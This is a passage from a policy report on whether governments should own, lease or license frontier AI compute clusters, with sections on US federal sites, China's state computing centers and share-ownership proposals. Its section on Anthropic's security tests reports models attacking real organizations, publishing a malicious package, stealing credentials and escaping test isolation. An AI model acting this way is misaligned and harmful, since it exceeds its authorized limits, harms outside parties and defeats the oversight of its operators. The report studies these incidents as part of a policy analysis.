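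Current federal leasing is much closer to private ownership with a federal landlord than to custody. Leasing could become a kind of custody by contract, but only at sites whose developers agreed to it.

### Trading permits for security

In early 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, called for "Special Compute Zones", areas on federal land and elsewhere where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, AI and computing companies would commit to protecting their models from the most capable foreign hackers.

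IFP argues that the market gives AI companies too little reason to invest in security. A company that spends heavily on it may fall behind rivals that spend the money on training, even though the whole country suffers if an adversary steals a model. Companies also lack the expertise to keep out the best state-backed hackers without help from intelligence agencies. In IFP's view, faster access to electricity is valuable enough that companies would have a business reason to spend on security if it were a condition of that access.

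When IFP made the proposal, a 5-gigawatt cluster would have been about 50 times larger than the biggest AI cluster. It would now be about four times the size of Colossus 2. The size threshold is unusual because a company would try to exceed it to receive the benefits.

IFP criticized Biden's order for doing too little to speed up permits, requiring clean energy, and setting security rules too weak to keep out determined foreign spies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* adopted the idea of the zones and also recommended dropping the clean-energy rule. The same think tank had published Hammond's plan for government-owned data centers in 2023.

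The Trump administration has largely dealt with the first two complaints. It has offered faster permits, and all three current projects include gas plants. The third complaint is harder to assess. The NNSA mentions safety and security evaluations as a condition of any Savannah River lease, but the public announcements contain no commitment like the one IFP wanted. If the leases don't contain one either, the government will have traded its best leverage for jobs and electricity.

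Offering federal land gives the government only limited leverage. A company that found the security terms too expensive could build on private land, as the owners of the largest clusters have done. Developers would accept the terms only while federal sites saved them more time and money than the terms required. A licensing law could impose the same security standards on every large cluster, including those whose owners wanted nothing from the government.

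### Public ownership as a condition

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, would prefer to keep data centers off public land altogether. Representative Rashida Tlaib has introduced a bill to ban AI data centers on all federal land. If a ban proves impossible, the institute asks Congress, in *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, to require that public research institutions own and operate any data center there.

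The other conditions concern the surrounding community. A project that drew on local water or regional power lines would need state and local approval. It would have to run on renewable energy at every hour, with no diesel generators for backup. The gas plants planned at Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River would all break this rule. The project would also have to make payments equal to the taxes it avoided by being on federal land, and report to a federal agency every month.

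The Constitution gives Congress broad authority over federal property, so Congress could set rules for data centers on federal land by statute. The AI Now Institute notes that Congress has already made federal facilities obey state permitting rules under the Clean Air Act. Unlike a lease negotiated by one administration, a statute would stay in force until Congress changed it.

These conditions include real public ownership, but ownership would depend on whether a data center is on federal land, not on its size. They would give the state no control over Colossus 2, and private developers would have a strong reason to build elsewhere. The institute would not see this as a great loss, because it wants public data centers to support research outside the race to build bigger models. State control of frontier AI would require a different law.

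### The supercomputers the government already owns

El Capitan, the Energy Department's current flagship supercomputer, is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and has about 44,500 AMD chips. Each is almost exactly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so the machine has about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Colossus 2's total. The department uses it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons.

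The department's planned machines are larger, but they will not close the gap. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia and Oracle would help build at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If its chips match those at Meta's Aiken site, it will have about 250,000 H100-equivalents:

| Computer or site | Approximate H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
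|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 3% |
| Solstice (planned) | 250,000 | 17% |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 69% |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 100% |

Two more machines, Lux and Discovery, will use AMD chips at Oak Ridge. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the companies would supply the machines and the capital, the Department of Energy would host them, and both sides would share the computing power. This arrangement makes it harder to classify the machines as either government supercomputers or private ones on government land.

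Leases could provide public computing power in a similar way. McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* that applicants for the Idaho land could discuss supplying the Department of Energy with computational resources. If Brookfield's tenants at Paducah gave the government 5% of the campus's planned capacity as part of the rent, public researchers would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the capacity of El Capitan.

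## State-backed computing centers in China

The American government owns some modest-sized supercomputers and the land under a few planned clusters. In China, cities, provinces and state-owned companies have spent heavily on AI computing and own a large part of it, so China is a test of how much control public ownership brings.

### East Data, West Computing

Chinese planners proposed a program called East Data, West Computing in 2020 and launched it in 2022. China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* describes eight computing hubs, three in the east and five in the west, with ten data center clusters. The eastern hubs are around Beijing, Shanghai and the cities of the Pearl River Delta. The western hubs are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and the Chengdu-Chongqing area. An official quoted by Xinhua Silk Road compared the program to the state projects that carry water from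 south to north and electricity from west to east.

The east has most of the customers but is running short of land and energy for data centers, according to Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West*. The west has cold air, wind and sun. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* puts the price of some western solar power at 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. Planners wanted work that needs an instant response to stay in the east and everything else to move. Training is a good candidate for moving because a two-month run works just as well 1,000 kilometers from the engineers who started it.

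Companies were less keen on the program. The research institute MERICS argues in *Oceans of data lift all boats* that it "defies market logic" because firms prefer to process data near their customers. Data centers in Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia more than 1,200 kilometers from Beijing, were already two-thirds idle in 2021.

### Who owns an intelligent computing center

The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, issued in 2023 by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other agencies, uses "intelligent" for computing optimized for AI. An intelligent computing center is therefore a data center, of any size or ownership, that is full of AI chips, as opposed to one that stores files or runs scientific simulations. By June 2026 China had more than 500 of them in use and nearly 400 planned or under construction, according to *500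 Intelligent Computing Centers Nationwide* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

Guo (2026), in *Making 500 Intelligent Computing Centers Useful and Profitable*, divides the operators into four groups. Guo, who works at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, gives market shares for the first three, and the last share below is what remains:

| Operator | Market share | Finances |
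|---|---|---|
| The three state telecom companies | 28% | Profitable overall |
| Public cloud companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent | 25% | Close to breaking even |
| Specialist computing companies | 22% | Large profits at the top, heavy losses among small firms |
| Platforms owned by local governments | About 25% | Much of the idle capacity |

On these figures, state-owned operators have roughly half the market, though their share of the chips may differ. The table covers companies that run centers, and these companies may not have paid for them.

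Local governments fund computing in several ways. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million yuan for "computing vouchers" that subsidize customers' bills. The city has also set up a 3 billion yuan investment fund for information technology. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that Jiujiang, a river port in Jiangxi province, subsidizes electricity and has a 2 billion yuan fund that gives priority to power and computing projects.

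These sums are large for a city but small for a frontier developer. Jiujiang's whole fund, about $295 million, would buy roughly 9,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's cost per unit.

### Official capacity in H100-equivalents

China had 2,592 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, a ministry official told reporters in Zhou and Zhao (2026), *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2,592 EFLOPS*. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. The official did not give a numerical precision, but CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, labeled the March figure of about 1,880 EFLOPS as 16-bit. If September's figure is 16-bit too:

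2,592 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.6 million H100-equivalents

That is less than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 and about 8% of the world total that Epoch AI's September estimates imply. Guo gives China a larger share, 14.5% at the end of 2025.

If some operators reported 8-bit speeds or counted sparsity, the true figure could be as low as 1.3 million. Officials seem to have changed their method before. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024, while the Digital China Summit (2025) cites 748 EFLOPS for the first quarter of 2025, an increase too large to come from chips installed in three months. An earlier national target used 32-bit operations, as Hanso (2025) notes in *More than Meets the AI*, so the ministry probably switched to 16-bit, at which AI chips are many times faster.

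The conversion also treats all chips as interchangeable. Ten slow chips may count as one H100, but they need more networking and electricity, and developers may have no good software for them. The 2.6 million is therefore a generous estimate of what Chinese developers could use for training in China.

Most of the centers must be small. Guo put the June total at 2,185 EFLOPS, which is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. Even if the 500 centers held all of it, they would average 4,400 H100-equivalents each, less than a twentieth of the cutoff in the 2023 American order.

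The ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). That is 9.9 million H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision, well under half of what the United States probably had in September 2026.

### Idle chips

In 2025 China's intelligent computing centers could have supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours, and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. Huxiu reported these figures from a research institute under the ministry. The research arm of Inspur, a server maker, estimates average use at about 30%.

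Some of the more dramatic figures on idle capacity need careful reading. Huxiu's *China's Computing Glut Is a False Problem* (2026) objects that JPMorgan's widely quoted estimate, that up to 80% of Chinese data centers may be idle, mixes ordinary data centers with AI ones. The article also lists five measures that people in the industry call utilization, from the share of racks that contain any equipment to the share of computing that earns money.

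A Tencent Cloud executive, Zhang Jin, got to 30% by multiplying two averages, as reported in Huxiu's *Beware the Computing Bubble* (2026):

0.6 (how fast the chips run) × 0.5 (how fully customers load them) = 0.3

A fully busy cluster would still score only 60% by this measure. Even frontier training runs fall well short of their chips' peak speed, so a score below 100% doesn't mean a cluster is idle, and the 0.5 is more informative.

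In Guo's breakdown, centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips are nearly full, while most of those with lesser-known brands are idle. The best centers with a few thousand chips reach 60% to 85% utilization, but most state-owned or western centers of that size run at 25% to 45%. Clusters of 10,000 chips or more run at 25% to 40%. State ownership can't fully explain the low utilization, since the state-owned telecom companies make money.

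Huxiu describes local officials who must meet targets for investment, racks and petaflops, whereas AI companies care about the hourly price of chip time and whether the chips suit their software. A center can meet all of the officials' targets without having a customer. In 2024 public bodies and companies issued 458 tenders related to such centers, and one rural county in Shandong planned to spend 1.5 billion yuan. According to The Strategist, President Xi Jinping complained at a party meeting, asking whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

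CAICT's *Research Report on Intelligent Computing Services* (2026), from the ministry's research institute, explains that a company moving a model between different manufacturers' chips often has to rewrite a lot of code. Many companies would rather wait for Nvidia or Huawei hardware than rewrite their code to use a cheap, half-empty hall in Gansu. The halls may also be in the wrong place. Local governments planned many of them for training, but demand is moving toward inference, which customers want close by. Guo notes that a signal from some regions takes 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, but some newer uses need it to take about five.

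### Pooling capacity and requiring Chinese chips

Beijing's main answer is to connect the centers. Under a 2025 ministry plan that CAICT summarizes, officials would finish common standards and identifiers for computing resources by 2026 and link nearly all public computing capacity by 2028. Customers could then search the network for spare chips and rent them without knowing who owned them. The ministry worked on the idea with the three state telecom companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*.

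By September 2026, Chinese officials were monitoring more than 60% of the country's computing capacity through a unified platform, People's Daily reported in *Over 60% of Computing Power Now Monitored* (2026). The newspaper calls this a single national ledger. American officials have no equivalent. But the platform exists to match jobs with spare machines, and a ledger of free capacity does not show which models the chips are training.

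The central government has also made new centers harder to start. The Strategist reports a minimum utilization rate of 60% and a ban on new large data centers in cities where existing ones have utilization below 50%. Most of the centers in Guo's figures would fail the 60% minimum if officials enforced it strictly.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips and had ordered early-stage projects to remove foreign ones. That month China also began to subsidize up to half the electricity costs of data centers that use domestic chips. By June 2026 officials were drafting a five-year plan to spend about $295 billion on a national network of AI data centers, with 80% of the technology coming from Chinese suppliers (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*).

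These rules give Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers. They also leave public centers with hardware that the leading developers might not have chosen, and with less of it than planned. Huxiu puts demand for domestic AI chips at over 4.2 million a year and likely supply at about 2.6 million.

### Where companies train the leading models

The best-known Chinese developers mostly rely on clusters that they own or rent from other companies. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that almost none of the chips in its cloud servers were idle. Tencent's president blamed a lack of GPUs for the company's capital spending rising only 3% in 2025, according to China Securities Journal (2026). Neither company would be short of computing power if the empty public centers were a good substitute.

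CAICT credits intelligent computing centers with speeding up the training of Baidu's Ernie and Huawei's Pangu models. But it uses that term for both public and private sites, and both companies run large data centers of their own.

Much of the training happens outside China. Reuters' *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* relays a Financial Times report from November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia, in leased data centers owned and operated by non-Chinese companies. Huxiu reports that Chinese investors account for a third of the $49 billion committed to data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor.

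ForkLog's *Chinese Tech Giants Shift AI Training Overseas Amid Chip Restrictions* notes that DeepSeek was an exception to the move overseas, and the company now plans to build in China. Phoenix New Media's *DeepSeek Plans Large AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes a gigawatt of capacity in the city of Ulanqab, some in DeepSeek's own buildings and some leased, with part of it expected to open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek will reportedly install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). Huawei rates that generation at about half the H100's 8-bit speed, so the cluster would be equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s. Zhipu AI also plans a gigawatt of capacity, using only Chinese chips.

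Ulanqab is in one of the program's western hubs, so the state influenced where DeepSeek is building. Cheap power and cold weather attracted the company, and DeepSeek will own its part of the site.

Renting chips abroad is becoming harder for Chinese companies. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires licenses for advanced chips sent to overseas data centers that serve them. Reports differ on when the rule takes effect. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a delay of 90 days, while Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* gives November 19. Within weeks, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*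 (2026). ByteDance and others have found that they can train models by linking large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips (Liu, in *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training*).

Public bodies in China have at least one very large cluster, the Sugon 8000, which has 100,000 Chinese chips and is housed at a core site of the national supercomputing network in Zhengzhou. According to People's Daily, it serves 26 fields, including new materials and drug discovery. It looks more like a public option for researchers than a place where the state supervises frontier training.

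### Control without title

China's arrangement is nearly the opposite of the limited-ownership design. Governments and state companies own hundreds of centers, most of them far too small for frontier training, while private companies own or rent the clusters used to train the leading models. The pattern is less clear for the state telecom companies, which have the money and sites for large clusters, although the firms known for frontier models are not their subsidiaries.

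A size cutoff would not necessarily change that. None of the Chinese sites that Epoch AI tracked in September 2026 reached 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the 2023 American cutoff, a Chinese ownership law might not have covered DeepSeek's planned Huawei cluster. The cutoff would have to be lower in China than in the United States, and the state would then acquire more clusters that no frontier developer uses.

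Beijing influences frontier training mainly through approvals, electricity prices, chip policy and its authority over the companies. When the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first, according to Asia Times. The government did not need to own any servers to make that request, which could affect which chips Alibaba trains on for years.

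Such tools affect how much computing power a company has next year, so a training run that begins today could finish long before they took effect. To stop that run, officials would have to order the company to end it, much as a licensing regulator would. A company whose staff and offices are in China would probably obey. But if the run were in Johor, the landlord's engineers would be the ones able to cut the power, and they answer to Malaysian law. The US government also has some say over that site because it licenses the chips.

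An American ownership law would have the same gap if developers could rent large clusters overseas. It could also suffer from conflicting aims, as China's chip rules do. The Chinese government bought capacity partly to please local officials and support domestic manufacturers, and ended up with many centers that AI companies don't want. To control frontier AI by owning the largest clusters, a state would have to buy the chips that the best developers prefer, even when a domestic supplier or a struggling province wanted the order.

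## What ownership would add to regulation, and what it would risk

A licensing law can set security standards, mandate reports and require permission for each large training run. Buying the clusters would cost the public tens of billions of dollars more, so supporters of ownership have to show what an owner could do that a regulator could not.

### The case for a public owner

Company executives now decide when a frontier training run starts and stops. If the state owned the clusters, officials who answered to an elected government could decide instead. Aschenbrenner wanted this chain of command for military reasons. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want voters to have more say over what AI is for. They propose turning OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies. National laboratories supervised by Congress would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. The agencies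 would take no advertising and would train only on licensed data.

Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI companies built their products out of the public's collective work, so taxpayers should, in fairness, own the industry if they bail it out. This argument supports sharing the profits or owning the models better than it supports owning a few very large data centers.

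Ownership might also protect models from foreign spies. Aschenbrenner thought companies could not do this without the intelligence agencies. A government facility could admit only vetted staff and disconnect its machines from outside networks, but a license could require the same precautions on a private campus. The main difference is that the government would pay for them, so a company would no longer have to choose between spending on guards and on chips. Ownership would also put the country's best models in a few well-known buildings, so spies would know where to look.

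An owner can also halt a training run immediately, but so can officials who have custody of a private cluster and control its power supply.

Commercial racing is harder to end with a license, because licensed companies would still compete for the same customers. Schneier and Sanders complain of "perpetually dueling training runs", each larger than the last and aimed partly at impressing investors. They want the public to decide how much training is worth its cost. With only one frontier project in the country, nobody would need to cut a safety test short because a rival was about to release a model. A regulator could relieve some of this pressure by slowing every company equally. Anthropic might welcome that, since it supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing frontier development.

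A national monopoly would not restrain foreign competitors and might spur them on. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that a secret government project would draw the United States into a contest of giant construction projects, at which China excels, and cites Chinese plans for 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* adds that the more Americans describe frontier AI as a potential weapon, the more reason China has to treat American laboratories as part of a national security project. State ownership would remove any doubt that they are. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government ownership of the large plants that made bomb material, but the Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949.

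### The case against

Adam Thierer set out the free-market case in June 2026 for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. Thierer was responding to proposals for the government to own AI companies or large shares in them, so some of the arguments need adjusting to apply to clusters.

Thierer describes markets as a way of discovering which ideas work. If the government owned AI systems, officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and would tend to preserve what already existed. Several of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and a committee might never have backed them.

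A size cutoff would address much of this concern, since anyone could still start a company and experiment on a smaller cluster. Frontier training is also not the open contest that Thierer describes, because five companies hold most of the world's AI computing power. But some methods can be shown to work only at large scale. A researcher turned down by one company today can try another, whereas if one agency controlled every large cluster, a researcher it turned down would have no other in the country to use.

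Thierer also expects capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. The economist Alfred Kahn argued in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later brought Kahn in to deal with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices, and Kahn concluded that the only effective remedy was to abolish it. But the board regulated private airlines, so its history is at least as much evidence against licensing AI companies as against buying their clusters. On state ownership itself, Thierer cites OECD reports of political interference and patronage in state-owned enterprises.

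Favoritism is a more immediate worry. According to Thierer, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government that owned a cluster could do favors more quietly, for example by giving a friendly company the first training slot on new chips. In the February 2026 dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models, a government that owned every frontier cluster could also have punished the company by leaving it off the training schedule.

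Chen's *The Big AI State* offers a partial reply. The US government already shapes the AI industry by offering land, easing environmental reviews and buying shares in suppliers. Chen criticizes how the Trump administration uses this power, but wants later governments to redirect it toward workers and the public instead of giving it up. Keeping clusters private has not kept politics out of AI, but companies can now survive a quarrel with the government because they have other places to train. A state monopoly would take those away. Published rules for allocating computing time, with a right of appeal, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

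The free speech objection applies almost as strongly to the limited design as to a full monopoly. Thierer quotes Greg Lukianoff, head of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, as warning that a government monopoly on advanced AI could be used to "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself." Private developers could still offer weaker models with other viewpoints, and contractors could train competing models on the public clusters. But officials would decide which of the most capable models were built.

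Chessen and Martell expect a secret, military AI project to arouse public suspicion, as nuclear power did. They count only 11 deaths from American nuclear power in 70 years, but say the industry lost public support because people associated it with weapons and feared radiation. They prefer the model of the Apollo program, which was civilian and open and spread its benefits through education and new industries.

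Apollo was not a private venture, though. NASA owned the launch site and hired contractors to build the rockets, so Chessen and Martell's objection is to secrecy and a narrow purpose, and a civilian agency could own clusters without either. But a facility designed to defeat foreign spies can't be very open, so the more a government cites the threat of espionage to justify ownership, the harder it will be to run the clusters in a way that outsiders can check.

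Finally, the state would be supervising itself. Suppose a training run on a government cluster costs $2 billion and fails a safety test shortly before it ends. The agency that asked Congress for the money would have to decide whether to write off the run. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Partly because critics objected to this dual role, Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI law could assign operation and regulation to different agencies from the start, although both would probably answer to the same President. Private companies have a similar conflict when they judge their own models. An independent inspector would be an improvement whether the operator was public or private.

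### What the companies would keep

If the government took over the Ohio campus but Northfield kept its researchers, its training methods and the weights of its existing models, the government could not train a frontier model there by itself. Northfield could still sell its current model from smaller data centers and use them to improve the model through reinforcement learning.

Ownership would let the government refuse the company's next big training run. That may be enough if the government only wants to prevent certain runs, but custody would achieve nearly the same result for far less money. If the aim is for the state to lead in AI, it also needs the people and the methods, which it would not get by owning the machines.

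Schneier and Sanders would avoid this gap by taking over whole companies, but they would also cut the best-paid researchers' pay to civil-service levels and let anyone dissatisfied go elsewhere. A government monopoly on large clusters would help keep those researchers because few American employers could offer them comparable work, though foreign employers still could.

### Buying shares instead of machines

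The main ownership proposals in American politics in 2026 concern shares in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported Senator Bernie Sanders's plan in early June, and he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares. The President would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list, subject to Senate confirmation, and the commission would vote the shares to block harmful decisions. The fund would pay each American a dividend, at first a little over $1,000 a year.

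The bill's own size cutoff is $200 million in annual AI sales, and it covers companies that supply data centers and computing infrastructure, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*. At $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, a cloud company would reach that by renting out roughly 8,000 to 15,000 H100s all year. The fund would therefore own half of many companies that had never operated a frontier-scale cluster.

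President Trump's idea is milder. On June 5 he told reporters that he had been discussing public stakes with AI executives. Latitude Media says the stakes would be voluntary and passive, without votes or board seats, like the government's 9.9% holding in Intel. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5% stake in each leading company (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's share would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July (PYMNTS, 2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*). In October, Trump told TIME only that he might go ahead with the plan (Stan, 2026, *Trump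 says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Neither proposal would put officials in charge of any machines:

| Power | State-owned cluster | Sanders bill | Passive stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a run in progress | Yes, through the operator | Only by persuading the board to order it | No |
| Block the release of a model | Only if the contract covers it | Yes, if the decision reaches a vote | No |
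| Enter the data center | Yes | No special right | No |
| Share in the company's profits | No, but can charge fees | Half | About 5% on OpenAI's suggestion |

*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, promises the public equal representation on each company's board. That would give the government real influence. With half the seats, the public's directors could block a proposal, such as a planned merger or a new product, but could not pass one alone. However, a two-month training run might begin and end between board meetings. And if the company rented its cluster, as OpenAI does at Abilene, the engineers who could cut the power would not be its employees.

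Tech Policy Press makes a case for small, non-voting stakes. Many people distrust AI companies, and a public share would give taxpayers some return when companies benefit from government contracts, energy support or computing power. But a financial interest gives the government a reason to regulate them less strictly. Latitude Media cites Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who warns that a government with shares might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower their value. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* objects that Washington would be the companies' regulator, customer, subsidizer and shareholder at once.

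Some people who favor public control share this concern. Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, warned that public shareholding would encourage the government to remove regulations and suppress competition. Two months later, Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed public agencies. The positions are consistent, because an agency with no share price has less to gain from rapid growth. A state-owned cluster would have no share price either, but if its budget depended on fees from AI companies, its managers would want those companies to keep training.

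### Anthropic's security tests

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that some Claude models had attacked real organizations during these tests. An outside firm, Irregular, ran the test environments. The machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, although Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that there was none.

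In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

Nobody noticed the incidents for months. Anthropic found three of them in July, when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a sealed test environment. The earliest of the three dated from April, and Anthropic later found a fourth from January. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone would have had plenty of time to stop it. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day it saw signs of the problem.

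Public ownership of the machines would not have prevented this. If the government had owned them, hired Anthropic to operate them and let Anthropic bring in Irregular, the same misunderstanding could have occurred. Checking every network connection beforehand and monitoring the tests live might have prevented it. The government could require both as an owner, as the Atomic Energy Commission inspected its contractors and approved their subcontractors, but it could also require them in a license. A law limited to training clusters might not have covered these tests, because they ran on separate, dedicated infrastructure.

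Good operation also has limits. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic concluded that the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments, but also that the models had behaved badly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Isolation can also fail, as it did at OpenAI, where the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

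Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a state body, also reported an incident in August. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online. One case can't show whether public operators are more careful than private ones, but it is a reason not to assume they are. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to its records and staff to investigate the four incidents. A secret government facility might be slower to give outsiders such access.

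### The NSA's request

In the autumn of 2026 the US government reportedly slowed research at three AI companies without owning any of their clusters. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the request of the National Security Agency. It says Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) confirms the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

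The companies had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings and begun strengthening safeguards on their models. They did not mention a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

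The NSA is considering going further, with proposals under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the agency would see significant results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

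Officials thus got much of what ownership is supposed to provide without buying anything, partly because the companies were willing. Altman said publicly that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. If a company had refused, officials would have had to find a legal power to stop it, and ownership would make a difference in that case. VandeHei reports that the companies thought they might be able to crack encryption with enough computing power, which the owner of the large clusters could withhold. But such a search might not need a single large cluster. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project probably used fewer than 50,000 H100-equivalents, which a company could still have under a cutoff of 100,000.

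Informal pressure is also hard to challenge, because outsiders cannot read the rules and a company may not want to admit following them. Congress would at least have to debate an ownership law in public. But once the law was in force, officials could stop a line of research with a private instruction to a contractor, and the public might learn even less than it has about the NSA's request.

The episode also shows how the state's interests can conflict. The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, so learning of a new weakness early would help it do both. In this case it warned the public on December 2, sooner than the companies had expected. An agency that owned the clusters could have made the discovery itself, and no company could have pressed it to disclose.

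One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, so a government cluster with similar clearance rules would have to exclude some of the people it most needed or arrange exemptions for them. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and he expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies can do the research that Americans cannot.
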